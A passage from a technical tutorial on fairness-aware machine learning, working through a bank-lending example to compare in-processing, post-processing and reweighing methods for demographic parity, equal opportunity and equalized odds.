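In the census data, the constrained models closed the gap by moving women into the favourable class and men out of it. In the marketing data, they closed it only by taking the favourable prediction away from clients in the better-off age groups, because that reduced accuracy less. To prevent this, Zafar and colleagues offer a reversed formulation that minimises the covariance while limiting the extra loss. The limit can apply to individuals, so that nobody the original model accepted is rejected, but this lowers accuracy further for the same ratio.

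To approximate the decision more closely, Khatti and colleagues replaced the jump from 0 to 1 at the threshold with a smooth curve between 0 and 1. If everyone's value on the curve is within γ of 0 or 1, and the gap computed from these values is at most ε, then the gap in the actual decisions is at most ε + γ. A small γ requires a steep curve. With an ordinary sigmoid, the S-shaped curve of logistic regression, their models missed the required ratio of selection rates by a wide margin. When they made the curve 50 times steeper, the achieved ratio closely matched the required one.

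A bank can detect a poor stand-in without new data. It computes the actual gap in selection rates on the training records, using its planned threshold, and compares that gap with the covariance the learner controlled. If the covariance is near zero but the selection rates still differ, the stand-in is the cause, and a larger sample will not help.

### With or without the protected attribute

All these methods need the protected attribute during training to measure gaps between groups, but the finished model doesn't have to use it. The covariance constraint, for example, works with a group-blind model. Zafar and colleagues tested a group-aware version of the prejudice remover, which they regard as a legal problem because US law treats decisions based on a protected attribute as a form of discrimination in itself.

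The choice can matter more than the strength of the penalty. A group-blind model must treat people with the same profile alike, so it cannot produce the bottom row of the table. At λ = 0.15, its best option is still the original rule. From about λ = 0.18, the best group-blind rule is to lend only to people with the 0.8 profile. The gap in selection rates then falls from 62.5 to 30.8 percentage points, as intended, but group b gets 10 loans instead of 50, and its selection rate drops from a sixth of group a's to less than a thirteenth. Above about λ = 0.41, the bank lends to nobody.

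The example exaggerates the problem because it has only four profiles. A model with many features can shift weight from features closely tied to the group to features that are not, which is how group-blind models in the census data could improve. Even so, the bank should check the number of favourable decisions in each group as well as the gap, and both the difference and the ratio.

### Fairness-aware splits in decision trees

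A decision tree grows by choosing one question, or split, at a time, usually the one that most reduces uncertainty about the label (the highest information gain). It has no smooth loss to penalise. In *Discrimination aware decision tree learning*, Kamiran, Calders and Pechenizkiy (2010) instead built fairness into the choice of split and into pruning, the step that cuts back branches. According to Hort and colleagues, Kamiran's team tried three ways to choose a split: allowing only splits that do not discriminate, dividing the gain in accuracy by the gain in discrimination, and adding the two gains.

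Information gain can measure both. The table gives the gains, in bits, for the three places where a tree could split the bank's four profiles.

| Split | Gain about repayment | Gain about group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 against the rest | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 and 0.4 against 0.6 and 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 against the rest | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.67 |

An ordinary tree would choose the middle split, which separates repayers from defaulters best but gives more than twice as much information about the group as about repayment. A tree that uses the ratio chooses the last split instead. If the tree stopped there, only people with the 0.8 profile would get loans, the same rule that left group b with 10 loans.

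Adding the two gains makes sense if someone relabels the leaves afterwards, even though the sum rewards splits that separate the groups. Relabeling a leaf that contains mainly one group gives more control over that group's selection rate.

Each split is a local decision, so a series of fair-looking splits does not guarantee any particular gap in the finished tree. The gap also depends on where the bank sets the threshold. In *Fair tree classifier using strong demographic parity*, Pereira Barata, Takes and colleagues (2023) therefore aim for equal selection rates at every possible threshold, which is a stricter criterion.

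### Adversarial debiasing

If the bank uses a neural network, it can use a second model to measure the disparity. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models together. The predictor estimates the label from the features, and the adversary predicts the person's group from the predictor's output. If the adversary does better than guessing, the output still contains information about the group, and training adjusts the predictor to remove it.

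The fairness criterion depends on what the adversary receives:

- For demographic parity, it gets only the predictor's output.
- For equalized odds, it also gets the true label, so it gains only from information about the group that the label does not already contain.
- For equal opportunity, it gets the output but trains only on people whose label is positive.

At each step the adversary updates its own parameters to reduce its loss, L_A. The predictor, with parameters W and loss L_P, then moves against this direction:

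∇L_P − proj(∇L_P onto ∇L_A) − α∇L_A

Both gradients are taken with respect to W. The first term is the ordinary step towards better predictions. The second removes the part of that step that would affect the adversary's loss, and the third, scaled by α, increases that loss.

Suppose the predictor has two parameters, with ∇L_P = (2, 1), ∇L_A = (1, 0) and α = 0.25. The projection is (2, 0), so the result is (2, 1) − (2, 0) − (0.25, 0) = (−0.25, 1). Moving against this direction raises the first parameter slightly, which increases the adversary's loss, and lowers the second, which improves the predictions. Without the projection, the result would be (1.75, 1) and the step would reduce the adversary's loss.

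Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial training on an artificial dataset, using a predictor that took the protected attribute as an input. Ordinary training gave the attribute a positive weight. Adversarial training gave it a negative weight, which offset the information about the group that came in through another feature. Deleting the attribute would have left that information in place.

They then trained a logistic regression for equalized odds on the census income data, with sex as the protected attribute. Accuracy on the test data fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

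| Test data | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. But women with high incomes were hardly more likely to get a correct prediction than before. The true positive rates became nearly equal because the men's fell, and the false positive rates did so largely because the women's rose. A bank that adopted equalized odds to find more creditworthy applicants in group b would have gained almost nothing from such a result.

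Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor satisfies the chosen criterion if both models converge and the adversary is strong enough, but they note that neural networks usually do not meet the proof's assumptions. Their own training got stuck, and the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. They had to raise α gradually while shrinking the predictor's steps. They call the method "hard to get right and often touchy" and warn that poor settings make it diverge quickly.

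Divergence is easy to see because the losses swing or grow without settling. A weak adversary is more dangerous because its failure to find the group looks like success, as with a weak classifier in Feldman and colleagues' test. For demographic parity, an adversary that has learned nothing has a loss equal to the entropy of the protected attribute, which is 0.673 in the loan example. An adversary given the bank's original decisions could reduce this to 0.468, and the difference is the prejudice index of 0.205. After training, the bank should fit a new, stronger classifier to predict the group from the finished model's outputs. If this classifier's loss on held-out records is clearly below 0.673, the adversary missed information about the group. Repeating the training from several random starting points will show whether a good result was luck.

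### Constraints that fail on new data

A model can satisfy a fairness constraint on its training data but violate it on new data. Delaney, Fu and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *OxonFair* using Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit whose reductions approach turns a fairness constraint into a series of reweighted training problems. They trained three standard tree-based learners with default settings under an equal opportunity constraint.

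| Learner and data | Gap in true positive rates, training data | Gap, test data |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, census income | 0% | 8.8% |
| Random forest, census income | 0% | 7.5% |
| XGBoost, heart attack patients | 0% | 11.8% |

All three models had fitted every training label correctly. Their true positive rate on those records was therefore 100% in both groups, so they already met the constraint and it had no effect on training. When training accuracy is near 100%, any constraint on error rates may have no effect. Demographic parity does not fail in this way, because a model that reproduces every label selects each group at its base rate, and any difference between the base rates is visible during training. Delaney and colleagues recommend enforcing fairness on validation data that was not used for training. Their tool does this by adjusting thresholds, and the test gaps were between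 1.1% and 3.3%.

Less extreme models have the problem too. Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, trained neural networks on the COMPAS data and found that the gap between the sexes was larger on test data than on training data, especially with few records. Some fairness penalties doubled this discrepancy compared with ordinary training. The researchers also drew half of each training batch (the small set of records used for one step) from each group. The table shows the gap between the groups' average outputs on test data. DiffDP penalises that gap directly, and HSIC penalises a general measure of statistical dependence.

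| Penalty | 250 training records | 2,500 records | 2,500 records, balanced batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffDP | 0.056 | 0.026 | 0.003 |
| HSIC | 0.101 | 0.098 | 0.008 |
| Prejudice remover | 0.128 | 0.136 | 0.126 |

Overfitting shrinks as the data grows, and only the DiffDP row shows that pattern. Ten times as many records did not reduce the prejudice remover's gap, so the remaining gap more likely comes from a penalty that is too weak or too loosely connected to it. Balanced batches helped HSIC far more than additional data did, perhaps partly because they give the learner a better estimate of the disparity at each step. Khatti and colleagues prove that, for their penalty, the estimated gradient is correct on average if every batch contains the same number of people from each group.

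In theory, the size of the smallest group is the limiting factor. In the bound that Laakom and colleagues derive for demographic parity, the possible discrepancy grows with 1/(n_a + 2) + 1/(n_b + 2), where n_a and n_b are the group sizes. For 1,000 people, this sum is 0.0040 with equal groups, 0.0041 with the bank's 600 and 400, and 0.0109 with 900 and 100. For equalized odds, the limiting factor is the size of the smallest combination of group and label, which in the loan example is the 120 members of group b who repaid.

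*Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) gives a bound with a similar implication. Its sampling term is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the data and to the square root of the number of records, so if that share is halved, keeping the term the same size requires four times as many records. Other terms reflect errors in the estimated probabilities, and a larger sample reduces these terms only if it improves the estimates.

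Constraints can hold on new data when the training set is large and the model is fairly small. Khatti and colleagues report similar unfairness on training and test data under these conditions, with about 26,000 and 17,000 training records. The bank has only 1,000 records. If it holds out 30% of them for testing, only about 36 will belong to members of group b who repaid. The margin of error on the group's true positive rate would grow from about eight percentage points, with all 120 such members, to about 14, so the bank could not distinguish a constraint that holds from one that misses by ten points.

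## Changing the outputs of a trained model (post-processing)

Post-processing leaves the trained model as it is and changes how a bank turns scores into decisions. A bank that buys its scores from a vendor can still do this, because it needs only past borrowers' scores, group memberships and outcomes. It should set the new decision rule using records not used in training, then test it on a third set of records.

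### Group-specific thresholds

The simplest correction is a separate threshold for each group. To achieve demographic parity, the bank ranks the applicants within each group by score and accepts the same top share of each group, choosing the share that gives the highest accuracy.

In the loan example that share is 35%. Just below it, raising the common selection rate by one percentage point adds six people from group a with a score of 0.6 and four from group b with a score of 0.4. Approving the six adds 1.2 correct decisions on average and approving the four removes 0.8, so the bank gains. At 35%, group b has no applicants left with a score of 0.4. Approving the next four, who have a score of 0.2, would remove 2.4 correct decisions on average, so the bank stops there.

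In group b, the bank accepts everyone with a score of 0.4 or above, which is 140 people. In group a, it accepts the 200 people with a score of 0.8 and needs 10 more to reach 35%. It draws them at random from the 250 people with a score of 0.6, so each has a 4% chance. Accuracy falls from 70.4% to 63.8%.

For equal opportunity, the bank equalises true positive rates. It keeps the same rule for group b and accepts 68 of the 120 people in that group who would repay, or 56.7%. To match this rate in group a, it accepts everyone with a score of 0.8 and a random 29.3% of those with 0.6. The selection rates are then 45.6% for group a and 35% for group b. Accuracy is 65.1%, which is higher than under parity because the bank can lend to more of group a, whose base rate is higher.

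Under both rules, 72 of the 140 borrowers in group b would default, compared with 18 of 50 under the original threshold. This increase violates neither criterion, but a default can leave a borrower worse off than a refusal, so the bank should also compare repayment rates among the people it accepts.

### Equalized odds and the need for a lottery

Equalized odds is harder to reach because two rates have to match at once. The standard method, from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), lets the corrected decision depend only on the model's output, the person's group and chance.

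In the simplest case the bank sees only the model's yes or no. It then has four numbers to choose: for each group g, the probability p₁(g) of lending after a yes and the probability p₀(g) of lending after a no. The new error rates follow from the old ones:

new TPR(g) = TPR(g) × p₁(g) + (1 − TPR(g)) × p₀(g)

new FPR(g) = FPR(g) × p₁(g) + (1 − FPR(g)) × p₀(g)

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The bank chooses four probabilities, each between 0 and 1, that minimise the expected cost of its errors while giving the groups equal new TPRs and equal new FPRs. The old rates are fixed, so the cost and the constraints are linear in these probabilities. The problem is therefore a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

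For the bank's original decisions, the solution is to confirm 53.5% of the approvals in group a and overturn none of the refusals. In group b, it is to confirm every approval and overturn 26.5% of the refusals. Accuracy falls to 57.9%. The result is poor because the bank chooses which refusals to overturn at random from all 350 in group b, and most of those applicants have a score of 0.2.

The bank can do better with the scores. The table gives both error rates for every threshold. Each group's ROC curve plots these points, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis.

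| Scores accepted | Group a: FPR, TPR | Group b: FPR, TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 only | 16.7%, 44.4% | 0.7%, 6.7% |
| 0.6 and above | 58.3%, 86.1% | 6.4%, 26.7% |
| 0.4 and above | 83.3%, 97.2% | 25.7%, 56.7% |
| All | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true positive rate and the same false positive rate. In the lending example, no threshold for group a gives the same pair of rates as a threshold for group b, except by lending to everyone or to nobody. Finer scores would not necessarily solve this, because even continuous ROC curves may meet only at their ends or at a point with a bad balance of errors.

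The bank can also apply one threshold to some members of a group, chosen at random, and another to the rest. The group's rates then lie on the straight line between the two thresholds' points on the ROC curve. Such mixtures can reach every point between the diagonal, which represents pure guessing, and the ROC curve with its dents bridged by straight lines. The bank can satisfy equalized odds at any point where the two groups' regions overlap. The best such point is always on the upper edge of the overlap, which at each false positive rate follows the lower of the two groups' bridged curves.

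In the loan example, the best point has a false positive rate of 20% and a true positive rate of 47.8%. To reach it, the bank accepts everyone in group a with a score of 0.8 and a random 8% of those with 0.6. In group b, it accepts everyone with 0.6 or above and a random 70.4% of those with 0.4. In general, each group needs at most two thresholds. The bank lends to everyone above the higher threshold and no one below the lower one, and uses a lottery for people in between.

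| Rule | Selection rates (a, b) | TPR (a, b) | FPR (a, b) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 75%, 12.5% | 86.1%, 26.7% | 58.3%, 6.4% | 70.4% |
| Demographic parity | 35%, 35% | 46.1%, 56.7% | 18.3%, 25.7% | 63.8% |
| Equal opportunity | 45.6%, 35% | 56.7%, 56.7% | 28.9%, 25.7% | 65.1% |
| Equalized odds | 36.7%, 28.3% | 47.8%, 47.8% | 20%, 20% | 64.5% |

Hardt and colleagues found the same order of costs in a case study of 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed a lender that profits from a group of borrowers if at least 82% of them don't default. A single threshold for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds costs more than equal opportunity because it limits the lender's accuracy for every group to what the lender can achieve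 for the group its scores predict worst. Hardt and colleagues see this as an advantage because poor predictions reduce the lender's profit, which gives it a reason to improve them.

*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) still uses the same geometry. It describes a method that works directly with the error rates each group can reach, instead of searching over thresholds.

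### Reject-option classification

Another method changes only the decisions near the boundary. Kamiran, Mansha and colleagues (2018), in *Exploiting reject option in classification for social discrimination control*, model prejudice in past decisions as a small adjustment to the decision maker's impression of someone's merit, up for one group or down for the other. This adjustment changes the outcome only in close cases, so those are the decisions that may be discriminatory.

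The bank picks a margin η and treats every score from 0.5 − η to 0.5 + η as uncertain. Within this band, it approves applicants from the disadvantaged group and rejects the rest. Outside the band, it keeps the ordinary decision. This is equivalent to using a threshold of about 0.5 + η for group a and 0.5 − η for group b, so the method is a form of group-specific thresholds in which η is the only setting.

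With η = 0.1, the band contains the scores 0.4 and 0.6. The bank then lends to people who score 0.8 in group a and 0.4 or above in group b, with no lottery. This rule also ranked first under the penalty on the gap in selection rates. A smaller margin would change no decisions. With a margin of 0.3, the bank would lend to everyone in group b and nobody in group a. Real scores are less coarse, but the margin still needs testing. The version in AIF360 searches over 100 thresholds and 50 margins by default and aims to keep the difference in selection rates within five percentage points.

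As with massaging, the bank can claim to be correcting biased judgements only if the labels record human decisions. If they record repayment, the bank can still use the method to reach parity.

The name "reject option" is also misleading. In decision theory, it means that the classifier declines to decide and leaves the case to someone else, but Kamiran and colleagues' method immediately replaces the uncertain label with a new one. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) describes a post-processing method that does withhold decisions, with limits on both unfairness and the share of cases withheld. A reviewer who reads "reject option" in a system's documentation should ask whether a person looks at the uncertain cases.

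Two variants find the uncertain cases differently. One trains several classifiers and selects the people on whom they disagree. The other adds situation testing, a legal procedure that compares a person with similar people from the other group.

### LinearPost and decisions without the protected attribute

All the rules so far require the bank to know the applicant's group when it makes a decision, but the bank may not have this information or may not be allowed to use it. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (Xian and Zhao, 2024) presents LinearPost, which works with or without this information. The method covers all three fairness criteria and decisions with more than two outcomes.

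The method adds a fairness cost to the expected cost of each possible decision and picks the decision with the lowest total. For loans and demographic parity, this reduces to a threshold rule. If the bank knows the group, each group has its own threshold, t_a or t_b. If not, each applicant gets a weighted average:

threshold(x) = P(A = a | x) × t_a + P(A = b | x) × t_b

The probabilities come from a second model that predicts the group from the features x. The bank proceeds in four steps:

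1. Train one model to predict the label and another to predict the group, without any fairness constraint.
2. If the fairness target is strict, calibrate the group model, so that among people to whom it gives a 70% chance of belonging to group a, about 70% do.
3. Solve a linear program on a further sample, which determines the thresholds. This sample needs neither labels nor groups, because the two models supply estimates of both.
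4. Add a tiny random number to each score, which breaks ties and acts as the lottery where fairness requires one.

For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the second model has to predict group and label jointly, because a new applicant's label is unknown.

In the loan example, if the bank sees only the four profiles and wants exact parity, the linear program gives t_a = 0.774 and t_b = 0.090.

| Profile's score | Share in group a | Threshold | Who gets a loan |
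|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.20 | A random 54% |
| 0.4 | 53% | 0.45 | Nobody |
| 0.6 | 86% | 0.68 | Nobody |
| 0.8 | 95% | 0.74 | Everyone |

Both selection rates are 37.9%, so the rule achieves parity, but its accuracy is only 54.5% and it makes little sense as a lending policy. It gives loans to more than half of the people with the lowest score, who are the least likely to repay, and refuses everyone with a score of 0.4 or 0.6, because the lowest score is the best available sign of membership in group b. No other group-blind rule based on these profiles reaches exact parity with higher accuracy. If the bank lent only to people with a score of 0.8, accuracy would be 64.6% and the gap between selection rates would be 30.8 percentage points. From there, narrowing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by about a third of a point.

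Richer features usually allow a less extreme rule, but the problem is general. *Finite-Sample and Distribution-Free Fair Classification* (Hou and Zhang, 2024) shows that a group-blind rule under a very strict fairness constraint may lose all useful predictive power. A bank should therefore tabulate decisions by score before adopting such a rule. If people with higher scores are less likely to get a loan than people with lower scores, the rule is using the features mainly to predict group membership.

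Xian and Zhao prove that, apart from sampling error, the remaining unfairness exceeds the chosen tolerance by at most a measure of the group model's calibration error. In their group-blind tests on data about income, reoffending and job biographies, calibration often improved fairness or accuracy, though not consistently. In-processing methods sometimes reached higher accuracy but usually could not make the gaps as small. Knowing the group generally improved both accuracy and fairness.

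In OxonFair, Delaney and colleagues offer a simpler variant that assigns each person to their most likely group and uses that group's threshold. They found little difference in practice between this and a weighted threshold. With either variant, the bank has to measure the result on labelled test records, using people's true groups, because the inferred groups contain errors.

### Equal scores, different decisions

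Under the parity rule, a member of group b with a score of 0.4 gets a loan, while 340 members of group a with the same or a higher score do not. Many people would call this unfair, and legal limits on using A may rule it out.

Separate thresholds can correct an error in the scores when the same score means different things in different groups. This would be the case if people in group b with a score of 0.4 repaid as often as people in group a with 0.6. The bank can check by comparing the groups' repayment rates at each score. This justification does not apply to the loan example, because the scores there are accurate in both groups.

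The remaining defence concerns who should bear the burden of uncertainty. With a single threshold, it falls mainly on the people in group b who would repay, because the bank refuses most of them. Hardt and colleagues argue that the burden should move to the lender, which can invest in better data. The argument is reasonable, but in the example applicants still bear part of the burden, because the equal opportunity rule refuses 156 people in group a who would repay, compared with 50 before. A bank that uses this defence should count those people and be ready to explain the refusals to them.

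Reject-option methods treat the groups differently only within a band of scores. Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out that a rule for this band can also require similar individuals to be treated alike. To count the people affected under any of these methods, the bank can list everyone whose decision would change if they belonged to the other group.

### Arbitrary lotteries

A lottery can treat people differently even if they have the same score and belong to the same group. Under the equalized odds rule, it determines the outcome for 340 applicants, of whom 250 are in group a and have an 8% chance of acceptance, and 90 are in group b and have a 70.4% chance. An applicant who asked why she was refused would have to be told that the decision was random.

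How much of this is avoidable depends on the criterion. For demographic parity and equal opportunity, the example needs a lottery only because there are just four scores. With finely graded scores, the bank could move a threshold slightly instead of using a lottery, and Hardt and colleagues show that equal opportunity then needs no randomness. Even with four scores, the parity lottery achieves little. Without the 10 random loans, the gap would be 1.7 percentage points, and accuracy would be 63.6% instead of 63.8%.

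Exact equalized odds usually needs a lottery, but an approximate version may not. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) extend the linear program to let the groups' error rates differ by a chosen amount. In their illustration, a tolerance of five percentage points removed the lottery. Xian and Zhao also suggest dropping the randomization and accepting a small gap. The bank's coarse scores make this trade-off worse. If the bank accepts only applicants who score 0.8 in group a and those who score 0.4 or above in group b, it avoids the lottery, but the true positive rates differ by 12.2 points and accuracy is 63.6%, lower than with the lottery.

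A reviewer can find out whether a system contains a lottery by submitting the same applications several times and counting the decisions that change. If the bank keeps the lottery, it should store each draw. Otherwise a refused applicant could keep applying until she was approved.

### Noisy thresholds and small groups

The formulas treat the error rates as known, but the bank estimates them from a sample, and in a small group the estimates can be far from the true rates. Hardt and colleagues ignore this difference, as does *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (2019), which restates their linear program.

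The equal opportunity rule depends on the true positive rate in group b, which is estimated at 56.7% from 120 people, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points. The bank should accept 8% of the people in group a with a score of 0.6 if the actual rate is 47.8%, and 51% if it is 65.5%. The figure of 29.3% could therefore be wrong by more than 20 points in either direction, even if the bank knew everything about group a.

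The bank can measure this instability by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly resampling its records with replacement and recalculating the rule each time. If the thresholds vary widely between samples, the bank needs more data or a simpler rule. It should then measure the remaining gap on the test records, with a margin of error for each group.

A cautious bank can also aim for a smaller gap than the one it is willing to tolerate. Hou and Zhang calculate a safety margin that, with a chosen probability, guarantees the gap stays within the limit for any distribution of the data, without a lottery. The margin grows as a group's sample shrinks. With the constants in their proof, it would be far above 100 percentage points for the bank's 360 and 120 repayers, so it guarantees nothing at this scale. They say they did not look for the smallest possible margin. The bank could still use a safety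 margin, but it would have to calculate one with a less conservative method, such as the bootstrap.

Post-processing can be unreliable for very small groups. In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) applied six post-processing methods to a model that predicts whether students at a Canadian college will finish their programmes. The model was a replica of a vendor's system, which they treated as closed. Only 154 of the 168,550 students were in the category "unknown gender", which left roughly 40 for setting a rule and 40 for testing it. Methods that are fitted separately to each group gave unstable results for this one.

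Two of the six methods also directed their corrections towards groups that were already better off, because the implementations used group size to decide which group was disadvantaged. McConvey and colleagues found the problem by counting how each intervention moved false positives and false negatives between groups, a method they call error-type profiling. A bank can do the same with two small tables, one from before the change and one from after. This check is useful because a single fairness figure could improve even if the wrong group gained.

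A rule can also become outdated. Suppose the base rate in group b rises from 30% to 40% while the scores of repayers and defaulters keep the same distributions. The true and false positive rates stay the same, so equal opportunity still holds, but the group's selection rate under the parity rule rises from 35% to 38.1%. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) describes how to correct for this by estimating each group's new base rate from unlabelled data, adjusting the scores and choosing new thresholds.

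Some procedures have monitoring built in. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, first recalibrates the scores within each group, then chooses thresholds that reduce the equalized odds gap while keeping at least 96% of the original accuracy. After deployment, it monitors the results continuously. If they drift, it raises an alarm and the audit returns to an earlier phase.

### Poor scores

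Post-processing can't recover information missing from the scores. If the model did not use a feature that separates repayers from defaulters in group b, no threshold will separate them. *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), by Srebro and three other researchers, made this objection precise about four months after the original method appeared. It proves that correction after training can fall far short of the best possible result and concludes that fairness has to be part of the training.

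However, Hardt and colleagues prove that if the scores are close to the best possible predictions, the corrected decisions are close to the best possible fair ones. The two results are compatible because, as Xian and Zhao explain, the bad cases arise when the bank limits itself to a type of model that cannot produce the best scores.

Cruz and Hardt tested how often this matters in practice, using 11,000 models on six datasets. They compared pre-processing, in-processing and ordinary training, each with many settings. To make the models comparable, they first "unprocessed" them by choosing group thresholds that maximized accuracy, ignoring fairness. They then took the most accurate model and set its thresholds for different degrees of equalized odds. Within the margin of error, it matched or beat every other model at every level of unfairness.

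This is strong evidence for post-processing on large tables of data, but it doesn't show that the other families are useless. In three of the five main prediction tasks, the most accurate model came from a pre-processing or in-processing method. The tasks had between 0.6 and 2.3 million records each, and the corrected decisions used the protected attribute, so the result may not hold for a bank that has only 1,000 records or cannot use that attribute.

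Comparing the groups' ROC curves on test records shows whether the scores are worse for one group. If one curve lies well below the other, equalized odds will bring the better-predicted group down to the lower curve. In that case, the bank should try a stronger model or better features and see whether the lower curve rises. Hardt and colleagues recommend their correction only when such improvements are no longer an option.

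## How the same classifier can be reached through all three families

In the loan example, reweighing, a penalty on the gap in selection rates, and a pair of group-specific thresholds can all lead to the same 340 loans, because each one changes the score that members of each group need to get a loan. This depends on a few conditions, and when one of them fails, the choice of family affects who gets a loan.

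### Weights in the data and weights in the loss

With the sample weights from reweighing, the learner minimises

(1/n) × Σ w_i × ℓ(f(x_i), y_i)

where ℓ is the loss on one record and w_i is that record's weight. The bank can store the weights as an extra column in the dataset. A programmer can also leave the dataset alone and write a loss function that multiplies every mistake about a repaying member of group b by 1.6, and so on for the other combinations. Both versions give the same sum for every possible model, so they have the same minimum, although the first looks like pre-processing and the second like in-processing.

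Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, define pre-processing to include methods that change a record's contribution to the loss. Oldfield and colleagues also classify reweighing as pre-processing, while noting that the classifier uses the weights in its loss. A taxonomy that Defrance, Bied and colleagues (2025) reproduce in *BiMi Sheets* lists reweighing under both pre-processing and in-processing.

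Whatever the method is called, the learner has to accept weights. *Sample Selection Bias Correction Theory* (2008) reports that most learners do, including decision trees, logistic regression and support vector machines. For any other learner, the bank has to resample its records instead. *The more the merrier* (2025), a credit-scoring study, describes reweighing itself as resampling with replacement, so a reviewer should ask which procedure a bank used.

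Resampling matches the weighted loss only on average. If the bank draws 192 records with repetition from the 120 repayers in group b, it will miss about 24 of them. If it draws 288 from the 360 repayers in group a, it will miss about 162. *A Survey of Predictive Modelling under Imbalanced Distributions* (2015) warns that repeated records can cause severe overfitting. It describes an alternative, rejection sampling, which keeps each record with a probability proportional to its weight. The bank would keep every repayer in group b and half of those in group a. No record would be repeated, but the bank would lose about 375 of its 1,000 records.

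The identity also applies to the total loss, not to each training step. *Online Importance Weight Aware Updates* (2010) points out that doubling a gradient step differs from training on the same record twice. Suppose a parameter starts at 0, the loss is ½(θ − 1)² and the step size is 0.5. One doubled step moves the parameter to 1, whereas two ordinary steps move it to 0.5 and then 0.75. The difference is negligible with small steps but can matter with very large weights.

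### From weights to thresholds

Take an applicant with an accurate score p. If the bank lends to her, its expected weighted error is w₀ × (1 − p), where w₀ is the weight of defaulters in her group. If it refuses, the expected error is w₁ × p, where w₁ is the weight of repayers. It should therefore lend when

w₁ × p > w₀ × (1 − p), or equivalently p > w₀ / (w₀ + w₁)

Equal weights give the usual threshold of 0.5. The reweighing weights give thresholds of 1.3 / (0.8 + 1.3) = 0.619 in group a and 0.743 / (1.6 + 0.743) = 0.317 in group b. A score of 0.6 is now below the threshold in group a, and a score of 0.4 is now above the threshold in group b.

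A model trained with the weights still uses a threshold of 0.5, but a score of 0.6 in group a becomes 0.48, and a score of 0.4 in group b becomes 0.59. The bank makes the same decisions as if it had moved the thresholds instead, but, as with massaging, the new scores no longer estimate the chance of repayment.

A group's threshold depends only on the ratio of its two weights, so the bank could also discard some of the defaulters in group b. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) describes this technique for unequal error costs. Keeping 46% of them (0.743 / 1.6), or 130 of the 280, gives the same threshold of 0.317.

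Actual learners may respond less than the formula predicts. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves how to change the share of negative examples so that a standard learner makes the best decisions under unequal costs, but argues that this rebalancing has little effect on standard Bayesian and decision-tree learners. It recommends training on the original data and adjusting the decisions instead.

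### From a penalty to thresholds

Now suppose the bank maximises its accuracy minus λ times the gap, where the gap is group a's selection rate minus group b's. One more loan to a member of group a with score p changes the expected number of correct decisions by p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, and so changes accuracy by (2p − 1)/n. It also raises group a's selection rate by 1/n_a, which costs λ/n_a. The loan is worthwhile if the gain exceeds the cost. Writing P(a) for n_a/n, the condition is

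p > 1/2 + λ / (2P(a))

A loan to a member of group b narrows the gap, so the sign changes:

p > 1/2 − λ / (2P(b))

With λ = 0.15, the thresholds are 0.5 + 0.15/1.2 = 0.625 and 0.5 − 0.15/0.8 = 0.3125. The threshold moves further in group b because that group is smaller, so one loan changes its selection rate more.

This derivation would keep rewarding loans to group b after the gap had closed. At λ = 0.3, the thresholds would be 0.75 and 0.125, and everyone in group b would get a loan. The bank therefore has to stop raising λ once the gap closes, or penalise the absolute size of the gap, as in the earlier comparison of lending rules.

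### The three routes side by side

The reject-option rule with a margin of 0.1 is the post-processing counterpart.

| Family | Intervention | Score needed in group a | Score needed in group b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-processing | Reweighing | Above 0.619 | Above 0.317 |
| In-processing | Penalty with λ = 0.15 | Above 0.625 | Above 0.3125 |
| Post-processing | Reject-option rule with η = 0.1 | Above 0.6 | 0.4 or above |

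All three accept the 200 people in group a with a score of 0.8 and the 140 people in group b with a score of 0.4 or more. An auditor who saw only the decisions could not tell which intervention the bank had used.

With finer scores, the rules would classify a few people differently. An applicant from group a with a score of 0.622 would get a loan under reweighing but not under the penalty. No value of λ makes the penalty match reweighing exactly, because the reweighing thresholds correspond to λ = 0.143 in group a and 0.146 in group b. Reweighing derives its thresholds from the base rates alone, so it has no setting for how large a gap the bank will tolerate.

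### The fair Bayes-optimal classifier

The match is a special case of a general result. Statisticians call a classifier Bayes-optimal if no other rule could be more accurate given the true probabilities. Its fair counterpart is the most accurate rule whose disparity stays within a chosen limit. Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derive its form from the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a result originally used to find the statistical test most likely to detect an effect at a fixed rate of false alarms. Here the bank has a fixed allowance of disparity and wants as much accuracy as possible in return. It should accept an applicant when

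p > 1/2 + (t/2) × w

where w measures how much accepting this person adds to the disparity and t is the price of disparity. For demographic parity, w is 1/P(a) in group a and −1/P(b) in group b, which gives the penalty thresholds with t = λ. For equal opportunity, w also depends on p, because only loans to people who would repay affect the true positive rate. Solving for p gives one threshold per group again:

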